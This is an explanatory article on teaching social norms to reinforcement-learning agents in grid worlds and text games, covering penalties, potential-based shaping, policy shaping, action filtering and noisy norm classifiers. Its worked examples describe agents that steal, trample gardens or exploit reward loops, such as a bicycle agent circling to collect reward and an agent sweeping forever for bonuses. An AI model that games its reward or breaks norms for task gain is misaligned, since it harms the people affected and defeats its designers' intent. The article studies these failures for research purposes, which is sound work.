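# Teaching social norms to reinforcement-learning agents in games, and why they need prior knowledge of norms

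## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to follow a norm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest score. The program is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is called its environment. Games are convenient environments because they already have scores. But the score measures progress towards winning, and winning seldom depends on honesty, courtesy or leaving other people's property alone. An agent that learns only from the score will therefore act dishonestly or destructively whenever that is quicker. Researchers have tried to correct this by teaching agents social norms through written rules, punishment from other agents in the game, or language models trained on stories. How well these methods work depends a good deal on what the agent knows about norms before it begins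 to play.

### A game of ten squares

Suppose a game is played on a board with two rows of five squares. A courier has to carry a parcel from a gate at the left end of the bottom row to a door at the right end. The middle square of that row is a neighbour's vegetable bed. The agent controls the courier. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the square the courier stands on, and the actions are single steps north, south, east and west. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing an action in each state. In a game this small, the policy could be a table with one direction for each square. In larger games a neural network replaces the table, and learning means adjusting the network's numerical weights. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number, which is 10 when the parcel reaches the door and 0 at every other step.

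What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the total of the rewards over the whole game. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, puts the goal as choosing the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over whatever part chance plays in the game. Researchers often add a discount, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by that factor:

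return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the door through the vegetable bed takes four steps and returns 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Walking around the bed, through the upper row, takes six steps and returns 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90. Return is the agent's only measure of a policy, so its best policy is to trample the vegetables.

At the start the agent knows none of this. It tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that led to higher returns. An agent trained from scratch starts with random network weights, and everything it learns, including anything about vegetable beds, comes from playing the game.

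The courier's board is a grid world, a game in which the agent moves between squares on a simple map. Grid worlds are small enough for an experimenter to compute the best policy exactly and arrange the board so that the shortest route breaks the norm under study. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) call grid worlds the conventional choice for AI safety experiments, but they built three text games instead. In a text game, the agent reads a description of its location and the result of its last command, then acts by typing a command or picking one from a list. The description is incomplete. For example, a player in the locker room does not read what is happening in the meeting room, so the agent often has to choose without knowing the full state.

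Text suits the study of norms because people's judgement of an act often depends on its description, and because a text game can easily include other characters to help, cheat or interrupt. Language models used to judge behaviour also need sentences as input. The drawback is that different descriptions of the same act may lead to different judgements.

### Norms, rules and morals

Every game limits what a player can do. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a grid world in which an agent that tries to step off the board stays where it was and loses a point. A text game responds to an impossible command with a line such as "You can't go west". The rules of these games forbid such moves by making them impossible. The courier, by contrast, can walk across the vegetable bed and still deliver the parcel, and doing so is wrong only because people mind.

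A norm is a shared expectation about which possible actions are permitted and which are not, and people uphold it by their reactions. A sanction is a visible penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a violation, such as a scolding or a refusal to deal with the offender. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment set in simulated cafés and shops, walls block movement, but a move that violates a norm succeeds and then draws a public sanction.

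An agent learns about walls by bumping into them, since the move fails every time. It can't learn norms this way, because if nobody is there to object, crossing a vegetable bed has the same effect on its score as crossing bare ground.

If all the couriers took the upper row because it was better lit, that would be a habit, and a courier who took the lower one would surprise people without offending them. If only the neighbour complained, it might be a private quarrel. Hadfield and colleagues, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, therefore centre their account on third-party punishment, in which bystanders punish conduct that the group classifies as wrong, through mockery and exclusion as well as physical or material harm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of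 sanctioning, general in scope, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, define a norm without reference to punishment, as a function that takes the record of what an agent has done and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Each agent holds beliefs about which of these norms the whole population complies with nearly all the time. This differs less than it seems to from the view of Hadfield and colleagues, who also count it as evidence of a norm when people reliably avoid something that would have benefited them. Still, an agent built on the punishment-based definition will look for punishments, while an agent built on Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's will look for advantages that people pass up.

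Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define norms over a whole record of behaviour because some norms concern sequences. A prohibition can simply ban entering a square that contains apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger and a deadline. For example, in their simulated orchard, once the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps. A policy based only on the present scene could not reliably meet this obligation, because the scene does not show when the 20 steps began.

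A norm need not be a moral principle. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that morality is one normative domain among several, and that the norms computer scientists study in systems of interacting agents need not be moral or reflect human values. Many norms are local, and some are arbitrary. An arbitrary norm, which some papers call a silly rule, has no practical purpose that would let an outsider guess its content. An outsider who knows what vegetables are for can guess that a neighbour wants them left alone, but could not guess a ban on entering the square from the north on even-numbered turns. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, give dress codes and greeting rituals as examples of arbitrary norms, and stress that communities still enforce them vigorously.

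An agent can therefore follow every norm of its community and still behave badly, if those norms are unjust. Al Nahian and colleagues accept this limitation. They call their aim normative alignment and tie it to the standards of the particular group of people to whom the norms apply.

### Task reward and normative reward

The same researchers describe a robot that works in a post office and receives a reward for each form it stamps, but none for helping customers. The reward for stamping is a task reward, the number the game gives for progress towards its goal. A normative reward is an added number that measures how well an action fits a norm. It may come from a model that evaluates descriptions of actions, or from the sanctions of other agents. Keeping the two rewards separate lets a game's designer specify the task without also listing everything that decent people refrain from doing.

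The agent, however, has to weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the reward for its task. Suppose the courier loses 1 point for stepping on the vegetable bed. The penalty falls on the second step, so it lowers the return of the straight walk by 0.9, to 6.39. That still beats the 5.90 for going round, so the best policy is to walk across the bed. With a penalty of 2, the straight walk returns only 5.49, and the best policy is to go round. The norm is the same in both cases. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that right and wrong, unlike good and bad, do not come in degrees. Rewards do, so an agent given a prohibition in the form of a reward will break it whenever doing so gains more task reward than the penalty takes away.

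Counting violations is not enough to show that an agent follows a norm, because an agent can avoid violations by not attempting its task, like a courier who never leaves the gate. The evidence is stronger when the agent completes its task without violating the norm, even though violating it would have been easier.

### What an agent may know beforehand

An agent can bring two kinds of knowledge about norms to a game. It may know specific norms, for instance that theft is wrong or that people shouldn't walk through others' gardens. Or it may know how norms work, namely that a community has them and that a rebuke to one person is evidence of a rule that applies to others too.

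An agent usually gets its knowledge of norms from a normative prior, a model trained before the game begins to judge whether an action fits a society's norms. Al Nahian and colleagues used one trained on a children's comic strip about a well-behaved character and a badly behaved one. They applied it zero-shot, without training it on the new task, to text games that included a bank robbery and a post office. A courier with such a model would not have to trample anything to learn that people disapprove of it. The model's judgments are unreliable for norms that its training stories neither contain nor resemble.

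Knowledge of how norms work is closer to a skill. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield and colleagues define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. Wynn and colleagues want to measure this ability separately from memorised norms, because they think norms change too fast and vary too much between communities for an agent to rely on stored knowledge. They argue that the agent needs a "structural prior", a built-in assumption about the form that compliance takes. Attribution is the hard step, because people often sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the rule that the offender broke.

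The clearest example of this kind of knowledge is in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, which assume that a shared set of norms exists and that most others comply with it, but are unsure what the norms are. An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption helps. Suppose an agent starts with a 10 per cent belief that a norm protects the vegetable bed, and expects couriers to go round the bed 95 per cent of the time if the norm exists and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After the agent watches three couriers go round, it can use Bayes' rule to compare 0.1 × 0.95³ with 0.9 × 0.2³ and raise the probability of the norm to 92 per cent, without having stepped on the bed itself.

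If the agent did not assume that norms are shared, the three detours would be evidence only of three couriers' preferences and would imply nothing about what a fourth should do. An agent that initially assigned the norm zero probability could also never learn it this way, however many detours it watched. The assumption is a simplification, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents treat everyone else as certain of the norms. The two researchers concede that the others may be guessing too.

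An agent trained from scratch starts with neither kind of knowledge. When another courier is scolded, the agent's own reward does not change, and nothing in its initial weights marks the scolding as more important than any other event on the board.

### Four degrees of transfer

A courier who goes round the vegetable bed on the training board may have learned a norm, or may have learned a route. To find out which, experimenters change something and look at whether the behaviour survives. Transfer means keeping a learned behaviour in situations, layouts, games or norms that were absent from training. Knoks and Slavkovik list its absence, the failure of trained moral behaviour to reappear in new environments, among the important challenges for agents that learn from human feedback. It comes in four degrees, roughly from easy to hard:

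1. New starting positions. The courier begins in the upper row, or other couriers stand in different places. The board is the same, so a plain table of directions may be enough, provided that training covered the squares in question.
2. A new layout. The vegetable bed lies somewhere else. The old table is now useless, and the agent must have connected the penalty with vegetables, rather than with the third square from the left.
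3. A new game. The agent plays a text game in which it could take a lamp from a stranger's house. The actions, the observations and the score are all different, and only something as general as respect for property would carry over.
4. A new norm. The community enforces something the agent has never met, perhaps an arbitrary norm. The content of the old norm is no help. A method for finding out norms might be.

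Whether a new game or a new norm is harder depends partly on the agent. Knowing what norms require should help most in a new game, where familiar standards apply to unfamiliar scenes, but it may mislead an agent that faces a new norm. Knowing how norms work helps mainly with a new norm, and an agent with a lot of this knowledge might find a new norm easier than a new game.

It also matters which part of a system has transferred. Al Nahian and colleagues took a model trained on a comic strip and used it in new games without further training, but they trained new agents for each game. Their experiments therefore test whether the model's judgements carry over to new games, but don't test whether a policy learned in one game would work in another.

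## How can a reward signal carry a norm?

Suppose a player in a text game has to bring a lamp to a miner. The only reward is 10 for handing it over, which ends the game. The player can enter a neighbour's house, steal the lamp, walk to the mine and hand it over, which takes four steps. Or the player can go to the mill, sweep the floor, collect a wage, go to the shop, buy a lamp, walk to the mine and hand it over, which takes seven steps and wrongs nobody. At a discount of 0.95 per step, stealing returns 10 × 0.95³, or 8.57, and buying returns 10 × 0.95⁶, or 7.35. Superhero World, one of the text games Al Nahian and colleagues built, has the same structure. Beating an informant and shooting a robber finishes that game sooner than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender.

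An agent trained on the task reward alone will learn to steal the lamp. A designer who wants it to buy the lamp can subtract a penalty from the reward, multiply the reward by a norm score, adjust the agent's preferences when it chooses an action, or remove theft from the list of commands. Each method needs a judge, meaning whatever decides that an action violates the norm. The judge may be a written rule, a set of human labels or a classifier trained on stories, and we assume for now that it makes no mistakes.

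### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest form of reward shaping is

R = R_task − p·[violation]

where the bracket equals 1 if the action violates the norm and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the size of the penalty. The theft falls on the second step, so it lowers the return by 0.95p. Buying becomes the better policy once 8.57 − 0.95p drops below 7.35, which happens when p is above 1.29.

The designer has to choose p in the units of the game's score. If the miner paid 100 instead of 10, p would have to exceed 12.9, so a penalty that works in one game may be far too weak in another. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for every immoral action across 25 text adventures, whose designers had set the scoring without such a penalty in mind. Al Nahian and colleagues found sums of rewards hard to tune. The agent may favour one reward over the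 other, or settle on a compromise that neither respects the norm nor finishes the task.

The agent receives a penalty after it acts. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this lets the judge take consequences into account. Pulling a lever may do nothing or may flood a village, and only the next description shows which. But the delay also means the agent has to commit the violation, usually many times, before its policy shifts.

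Rewarding good conduct creates a problem that penalising bad conduct does not. Suppose the lamp game gave a bonus of 0.6 for every innocent action. The honest route would then return 10.97, but an agent that never delivered the lamp and kept sweeping the mill floor for ever would collect 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.95² and so on, which adds up to 12. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer routes or a delayed ending.

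### Why the safest kind of shaping cannot teach this norm

Researchers first used reward shaping to make agents learn faster, and any change in what the agent learned was a fault. A well-known example is the agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on each lap.

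Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule out such faults. The designer attaches a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. For the bicycle, the potential could be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount. Riding towards the goal now earns something and riding away costs something, so a circle brings no net profit.

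The proof is short. In the total return, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step's addition is discounted once, so it comes to γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps all that remains is

γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If every final state has zero potential, this equals −Φ(first state), whichever route the agent took. Adding the same number to every policy's return can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may give a worse policy the highest return, unless the designer knows something more about the game.

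This guarantee is a problem when a norm conflicts with the task. If the lamp game has a potential of −5 whenever the player is carrying a stolen lamp, and 0 otherwise, then taking the lamp adds −4.75 to the reward. Walking to the mine with it adds 0.25, and handing it over, which ends the game, adds 5. Discounted to the start, these amounts are −4.513, +0.226 and +4.287, which sum to zero, so stealing still returns 8.57.

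*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the result in another way. Many agents store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and playing on from there. Wiewiora proved that an agent with a potential-based reward makes the same updates as an agent without that reward whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ. With the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. A norm expressed as a potential therefore only changes the agent's initial estimates. The agent starts with a low estimate for carrying stolen lamps and raises it once it discovers that the miner pays anyway.

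The refund depends on the final potential being zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists this among the conditions that later authors added for games that end. If the potential stayed at −5 after the handover of a stolen lamp, the thief would finish 4.07 worse off, and the honest route would score higher, 7.35 to 4.50. But the extra reward would then be a penalty at the end of the game, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

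A penalty makes the honest route the best one, and adding a potential that rises with each stage of the errand may still help the agent find it. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers the best policy but not the speed of learning. A badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out.

### Multiplying the reward by a norm score

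Al Nahian and colleagues avoided choosing p by multiplying:

R = R_task × norm score

Their classifier takes a description of an action and outputs two numbers, its confidence that the action fits the norms and its confidence that it doesn't. The norm score is the first number in one version of the method and the first minus the second in another. The subtraction turns a reward into a penalty when the classifier is more confident that the action violates the norms. The effect scales with the task reward, so a game with a reward of 100 needs no new setting.

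This method also adjusts the reward after the agent acts. In the lamp game, it can't penalize the theft, because that step has a reward of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any score. The game rewards only the handover, and giving a miner a lamp looks kind however the player got it. Both routes keep their original returns if the handover's score is 1, and they keep their order at any other positive score. Multiplication can work when the game gives a reward at the moment of the violation. This is probably why it did well in Superhero World, which rewards the agent for completing each half of the mission. It did badly in the post-office game, where agents with a multiplied reward almost never helped customers, because helping one earns nothing and forfeits the reward for one of the forms.

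Negative rewards cause a different problem. Many games subtract a point for each step to discourage dawdling. If the theft has a task reward of −1 and a norm score of −2, their product is +2, and the agent is rewarded for stealing. The score also has to differ between actions. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that multiplying every reward in a game by the same positive number does not change the best policy. A classifier that gives theft and purchase the same positive score therefore has no effect.

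### Adjusting the choice

Policy shaping leaves the reward alone. At each step the agent looks up the Q-value of every available action, lowers those that the judge objects to, and then chooses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the rule

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·[score > threshold]

Here γ is the strength of the adjustment, not the discount, which is also written γ. The score is a classifier's estimate of how immoral the action is. The program puts the word "I" before the command and a full stop after it, then gives the resulting sentence to the classifier. The researchers set γ to 10, which in their words "effectively bans" whatever the classifier flags. For a player standing in the neighbour's house, taking the lamp has a Q-value of about 9. The adjustment lowers it to about −1, below the value of almost any other action.

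Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting the score itself, without a threshold. This worked less well because the classifier gives small, somewhat random scores to harmless actions. Those scores, which a threshold would have removed, disturbed the agent's choices.

Because the adjustment comes before the action, the agent can learn not to steal without stealing first. However, the judge must evaluate every available action at every step, whereas a penalty requires it to evaluate only the action taken. The judge must also work from the wording of a command, without seeing what the command does. If all the available actions are flagged, they all lose the same amount, and the agent chooses as it would have with no norm.

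The adjustment is also short-sighted, as Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethics in Action*, because it penalises the immediate action and ignores where that action leads. A step that looks innocent may lead to a part of the game where every remaining option is bad, while a small wrong now might prevent several later ones.

In the lamp game, adding a ban after training can leave the agent stuck in a loop. Suppose an agent has learned its Q-values from the task reward alone, and a designer then bans taking the lamp. The ban still allows the agent to enter the neighbour's house, which has a Q-value of 8.57, against 7.35 for going to the mill. So the agent enters, can't take the lamp, and leaves. Entering still has the highest Q-value, so the agent keeps going in and out until the game ends. Training with the ban in place fixes this only if the learning rule lowers the value of entering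 the house now that the agent can't take the lamp.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, do add their judge after training, but they blend probabilities instead of banning actions:

π(a) = (1 − α)·P_RL(a) + α·P_attribute(a)

P_RL is the probability that the trained agent gives to an action, P_attribute is the probability that the classifiers would give it, and α sets how much weight the classifiers get. If the agent would steal with probability 0.9 and the classifiers give theft a probability of 0.1, an agent using an even blend steals half the time. The blend is random enough to break out of a loop like the one at the neighbour's door, and a designer can change α without retraining anything. But in ten text games, the agent's average score fell from about 30 per cent of the available points to about 16 per cent at α = 0.5. At α = 1 it was about 12 per cent,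 roughly what random play earns.

Al Nahian and colleagues had earlier multiplied the agent's raw preference for each action, which can be positive or negative, by the difference between the classifier's two numbers. Taken literally, this formula has the same problem with signs as the multiplied reward. If the agent's preference for an action is negative and the classifier classifies it as violating a norm, both numbers are negative, so their product is a positive preference.

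### Taking actions off the menu

The designer could also delete "take lamp" from the neighbour's house before training starts. The designer then has no penalty to tune, and the agent never steals, even on its first day. Its best remaining policy is to buy the lamp. On the courier's board, the equivalent would be a wall around the vegetable bed.

In large games, nobody can list every possible command by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues use a language model, trained on records of people playing such games, to propose a short list of commands at each step, and the agent chooses from that list. A designer could place a filter between the language model and the agent. The filter would have to recognise a violation before the agent acts, using both the command and the current scene, because "take lamp" is theft in a neighbour's house but not in the player's own cellar.

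Deleting immoral actions prevents the agent from weighing their harm against their benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues examined expert solutions to their 25 games and found that 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral. Without those actions, the player would lose the points and might be unable to finish some of the games. Deletion also suits prohibitions better than obligations. A filter can stop an agent from robbing a customer, but it can make the agent help one only by removing every alternative. The agent also never tries a deleted action, so it doesn't learn about that action from experience. If someone later runs the same agent without the filter, its estimate of the value of theft will depend only on its initial weights and its experience with other actions.

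### When the judge makes mistakes

Real judges miss violations and flag innocent actions. Return to the penalty p in the lamp game, and suppose that the judge flags a violation 80 per cent of the time and an innocent action 10 per cent of the time. Each flag costs p, discounted by the step on which it falls. The expected cost of stealing is

0.8 × 0.95p + 0.1 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95³)p = 1.036p

and the expected cost of buying, with seven innocent steps, is

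0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶)p = 0.603p

Buying is now better only if 7.35 − 0.603p exceeds 8.57 − 1.036p, which means p must be above about 2.83. That is more than twice the 1.29 needed with a perfect judge. Missed thefts cause part of the increase, but most of it occurs because the honest route is longer and so leads to more false alarms.

With a perfect judge, the designer could have set p at 100. With false alarms, p also has an upper limit. Above about 12.2, the penalties from false alarms on the honest route outweigh the value of the lamp, so an agent that can quit at once for a return of 0 does better to quit. Like the courier who never leaves the gate, it would then have a clean record only because it never attempted the task.

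The range of workable penalties shrinks quickly as false alarms become more common. Throughout the table, the judge catches 80 per cent of thefts.

| Innocent actions flagged | Buying beats stealing when p is above | Quitting beats buying when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61 | never |
| 5% | 2.05 | 24.4 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 12.2 |
| 15% | 4.55 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 11.6 | 6.1 |

In the last row no penalty works, because any p large enough to make buying better than stealing also makes quitting better than both. The range of workable penalties disappears when the judge flags about 18 per cent of innocent actions. Beyond about 23 per cent, buying draws more flags than stealing does, so raising p makes stealing better relative to buying.

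These figures are too favorable to a classifier because they treat its mistakes as independent. A classifier gives the same sentence the same score every time, so its mistakes recur with particular wordings. In Superhero World, Al Nahian and colleagues described each action in three ways, and the classifier got several actions wrong under one set of descriptions. An agent trained with that set mixed good and bad conduct. In the lamp game, a single mistake of this kind can mean that no penalty makes buying the agent's best option. If the classifier catches every theft but also flags "collect wage" every time, p has to exceed 25.7 before buying beats stealing, but once p passes about 9.0 the agent does better to quit than to do either.

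Bans and deletions don't use p, but they are subject to the same errors. If a filter checks each of the route's seven honest actions once, with a one-in-ten chance of wrongly deleting each, the whole route has a 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, chance of remaining intact.

The rarity of violations also matters, because the rarer they are, the more innocent actions the judge can wrongly flag. The classifiers of Mujtaba and colleagues are right about 89 per cent of the time on average. But for killing and for trespassing, their labelled choices include only about 100 violations each, against nearly 20,000 choices without one. A classifier that caught 90 of the 100 killings and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other choices would raise around 2,000 false alarms, more than twenty for every killing it caught. Mujtaba and colleagues prioritised detecting violations, reasoning that a missed one may lead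 to harm. That is sensible when a false alarm does little harm, but false alarms add up over a long game.

One response is to adjust the penalty automatically during training. Li and colleagues give the agent a budget for violations. The penalty rises while the predicted violations exceed the budget and falls, though never below zero, while they are under it. In three games, the agent's conduct depended less on the penalty's starting value than it did on the value of a fixed penalty. The designer no longer has to guess p but has to choose a budget, which is also difficult with a noisy judge. In the lamp game with 10 per cent false alarms, a perfectly honest agent still collects an average discounted total of 0.603 flags. A higher budget allows some thefts, while a lower one makes the penalty climb to 12.2, where the agent starts to give up on the lamp. Li and colleagues' agent avoided this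 problem because it was trained on human labels from the games themselves, but such labels would not be available in a game that nobody had labelled.

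## Why does training from scratch so often fail to teach norms?

Every method in the last section relied on a judge that somebody had to supply. Training from scratch needs no such judge, because an agent with random weights learns from the game's own rewards and sanctions. Researchers have four main arguments against this approach: the score may not reflect the norm, the agent has to break the norm to learn about it, a few sanctions are consistent with many different rules, and what the agent learns in one situation may not carry over to another. Under some conditions, these arguments imply that the agent cannot learn a norm. More often, they imply that it learns slowly, unreliably, or in a form that doesn't work in new situations. More training can make up for slow learning, but it can't supply information that is missing from the rewards and sanctions.

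### A score that ignores the norm

An agent learns to prefer one action over another only if their returns differ. If the courier has two equally short routes to the door, one through the neighbour's vegetables and one past them, and both earn the same return, it can't learn from experience to prefer the second. Its choice will depend on its initial weights or on how the program breaks ties.

Commercial games contain many such choices. In one scene from the games Hendrycks and colleagues studied, the player can do the right thing, fail to help a victim, steal from the victim or destroy evidence, and all four choices earn zero points. Elsewhere, a player earns no points for helping an old man, loses none for blowing pepper in a butler's face, and gains points for gruesomely killing a lizard.

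In these games, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earn points for an expert player are immoral. A team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code from Infocom, a prominent game company of the 1980s, and labelling the morally significant events. The researchers then counted the immoral acts in walkthroughs, in which human experts take a direct route to the maximum score. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts, so the figure roughly reflects how often an efficient player has to act immorally to earn points. The label "immoral" covers any act with a bad aspect, even one that a good reason could outweigh, so some of these acts may be defensible.

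A game can penalise a norm violation and still make it the most rewarding choice. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop where an agent can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, which loses 0.1 for each step in the shop and 100 if it is caught stealing. Buying returns about 30, while stealing returns about 60 minus 100 times the shop's catch rate. The agent's best policy is therefore to steal unless the shop catches more than about 30 per cent of thieves.

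An agent whose score ignores norms will still avoid some violations. In Playground World, a text game by Al Nahian and colleagues, the player gets ready for a match and can interrupt a teammate on the way. Interrupting earns nothing, so the researchers expected any standard agent to learn to avoid it. With a discount factor of 0.95, each wasted step reduces the return by 5 per cent. But stopping to help a teammate also wastes a step, so the agent would learn to avoid that too.

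An agent that learns only from a game's score cannot learn a norm that doesn't affect the score. A penalty of the right size for breaking the norm supplies the missing information.

### Learning by breaking the norm

The agent learns nothing from a penalty until it incurs one. Suppose the courier has already learned to walk straight through the vegetable bed, and a designer then adds a penalty of 2, large enough to make the detour the better policy. On the square before the bed, the agent values stepping onto the vegetables at 8.1 and going round at 6.56. With the penalty, stepping onto the vegetables is worth 6.1. A typical learning rule moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is a tenth, the estimate falls to 7.9 after one violation and 7.72 after two, and it drops below the value of the detour only after the fourteenth, whereas a human courier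 could learn the norm by being told once by the neighbour.

The agent must also keep trying actions that it estimates to be worse, in case its estimates are wrong. If 5 per cent of its actions stay random, some of them will take it into the vegetables however long training lasts.

Arnold and colleagues give the starker case of an agent that would have to learn by trial and error that it shouldn't stab people. In their view, communities have norms precisely so that their members don't have to try forbidden acts themselves.

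In a simulation, however, nobody owns the vegetables. The agent can commit fourteen violations in a fraction of a second, and it can finish training before it meets any real neighbours. The violations are therefore a serious problem only when the agent has to learn among people. A designer can often avoid training among people for familiar norms, but this is harder for the unfamiliar norms of a particular community, because simulating that community's reactions accurately requires already knowing its norms.

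The agent could commit fewer violations by learning from other couriers' scoldings. An agent trained from scratch initially has nothing linking those scoldings to its own conduct. However, Li and colleagues, who built NormGym, cite earlier work in which agents promoted socially beneficial behaviour by sanctioning one another.

### One sanction, many rules

Suppose an agent joins a community that restricts when people may move. It waits on turn 1, moves on turn 2 and moves again on turn 3, and only the last move draws a sanction. At least three of the norms in NormGym fit this record:

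- Move only on even-numbered turns.
- Do not move on turns divisible by three.
- Do not move on two consecutive turns.

If the agent moves on turn 4 without a sanction, it can rule out the ban on consecutive moves. A move on turn 5 would distinguish between the other two rules. But the agent's record also fits a ban that applies only to turn 3, a ban on the square it entered on that turn, and many stranger rules.

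An agent cannot identify a norm from a finite record of sanctions alone, because there is always another rule that fits the record so far but differs on the next turn. To choose among these rules, the agent needs a prior assumption, from whatever source, that some are more plausible than others.

Such an assumption can reduce how much an agent has to learn. If an agent knows that its community enforces one of 50 rules, and each observation reliably eliminates half of the remaining candidates, it needs at most 6 observations, because six halvings can single out one rule from up to 64. An agent with no list of candidates might instead store a value for each action on each square of the board. On a 10 by 10 board with five actions (four directions and waiting), its table has 500 entries to learn. If the table also distinguishes the positions of one other player, it has 49,500 entries, and each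 further player multiplies that number by nearly 100. NormGym also has 50 norms and five actions, but its map is larger, at 11 by 15 squares.

The comparison of 6 with 500 is rough because 6 counts observations and 500 counts table entries, but both can be expressed in observations. If a rule can permit or forbid each of the 500 combinations of square and action, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible rules. Even with perfect yes-or-no observations, an agent would need 500 of them to identify the right rule, because each settles one combination and implies nothing about the rest. The list of 50 rules reduces this to 6. The entire reduction comes from the list, which someone had to draw up, and an agent that considers only the listed rules will never find one that is missing.

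Both numbers are also extreme cases. Most moves in a café are legal under nearly all the candidate rules, so watching them eliminates few rules. If each observation eliminated only one, the agent with the list would need 49 observations. The agent with the table doesn't have to learn all 500 entries, since it needs good values only around the routes it uses. The count suggests that learning without assumptions takes a lot of experience, but it doesn't show that learning fails in a small game with plenty of time.

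### A value is not a rule

A table of values is tied to particular squares, so it doesn't help once the vegetable bed moves. A neural network can do better because it tends to give similar values to similar inputs, so a penalty for stepping on one bed may also lower the value of stepping on another. But which inputs count as similar depends on the network's design and the boards it was trained on. If every training board had a green bed in the middle, the agent may have learned to avoid vegetables, the colour green or the middle of the board, since all three policies earn the same return in training.

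Scheutz and Little argue that agents trained by any form of reinforcement learning "never abstract any normative principles", and so cannot reason with principles, weigh one against another or cite them to justify breaking a norm. Knoks and Slavkovik similarly object that such an agent can justify an action only on the grounds that it maximised the reward.

The claim that agents trained from scratch never learn a general rule is too strong if it is about behaviour. An agent that spared the vegetables on a thousand unfamiliar boards would have learned something general, even if no one could find the rule in its weights. But the argument does show that behaving well on the training board is weak evidence of a general rule. Agents trained from scratch often don't behave well even there. In NormGym, the better of two designs completed its task without a violation in only about an eighth of tests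 on the layout it had trained on.

### Can the agent watch people instead?

An agent could avoid both an uninformative score and a long series of violations by learning from people who already follow the norm. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out a reward function that would explain it, and an agent can then learn to maximise that reward. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed this as a way of aligning machines with human values, but Arnold and colleagues replied that it could not teach norms by itself.

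They object partly to the data an agent learns from. An agent that watches thieves in the simulated shop will infer a reward for theft. An agent also can't choose which situations it observes, so it may never see the right conduct in others. If it sees one person call a nurse for someone in pain while another holds the patient's hand, it may not recognise that both are following the same norm.

Their technical argument concerns norms that depend on the past. For example, an agent walks between a kitchen, a hall and a garden. If it entered the hall from the kitchen, it must go on to the garden, and vice versa. The state is only the room the agent is in. When a reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. In the hall, however, neither action is right every time, and choosing at random is right at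 most half the time, so no reward of this kind can teach the agent to alternate correctly.

A designer who knows the norm can add the missing fact to the state, so that arriving from the kitchen and arriving from the garden count as different states. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) agree that this works in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. Without knowing the norm, though, the designer can't tell which facts about the past to record. If the state included the whole history, the agent would never meet the same state twice, and so could not apply what it had learned in one state to another. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz allow that a neural network with a memory might learn to store the relevant facts, though people might not be able to interpret what it stored.

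They also tested inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated care robot. The robot should give care if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. On each step, the person has a 0.1 probability of giving consent and a 0.1 probability of withdrawing it. After 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, the learner acted wrongly on 30 to 70 per cent of steps in every one of 500 trials, while a robot that guessed would be wrong on about half.

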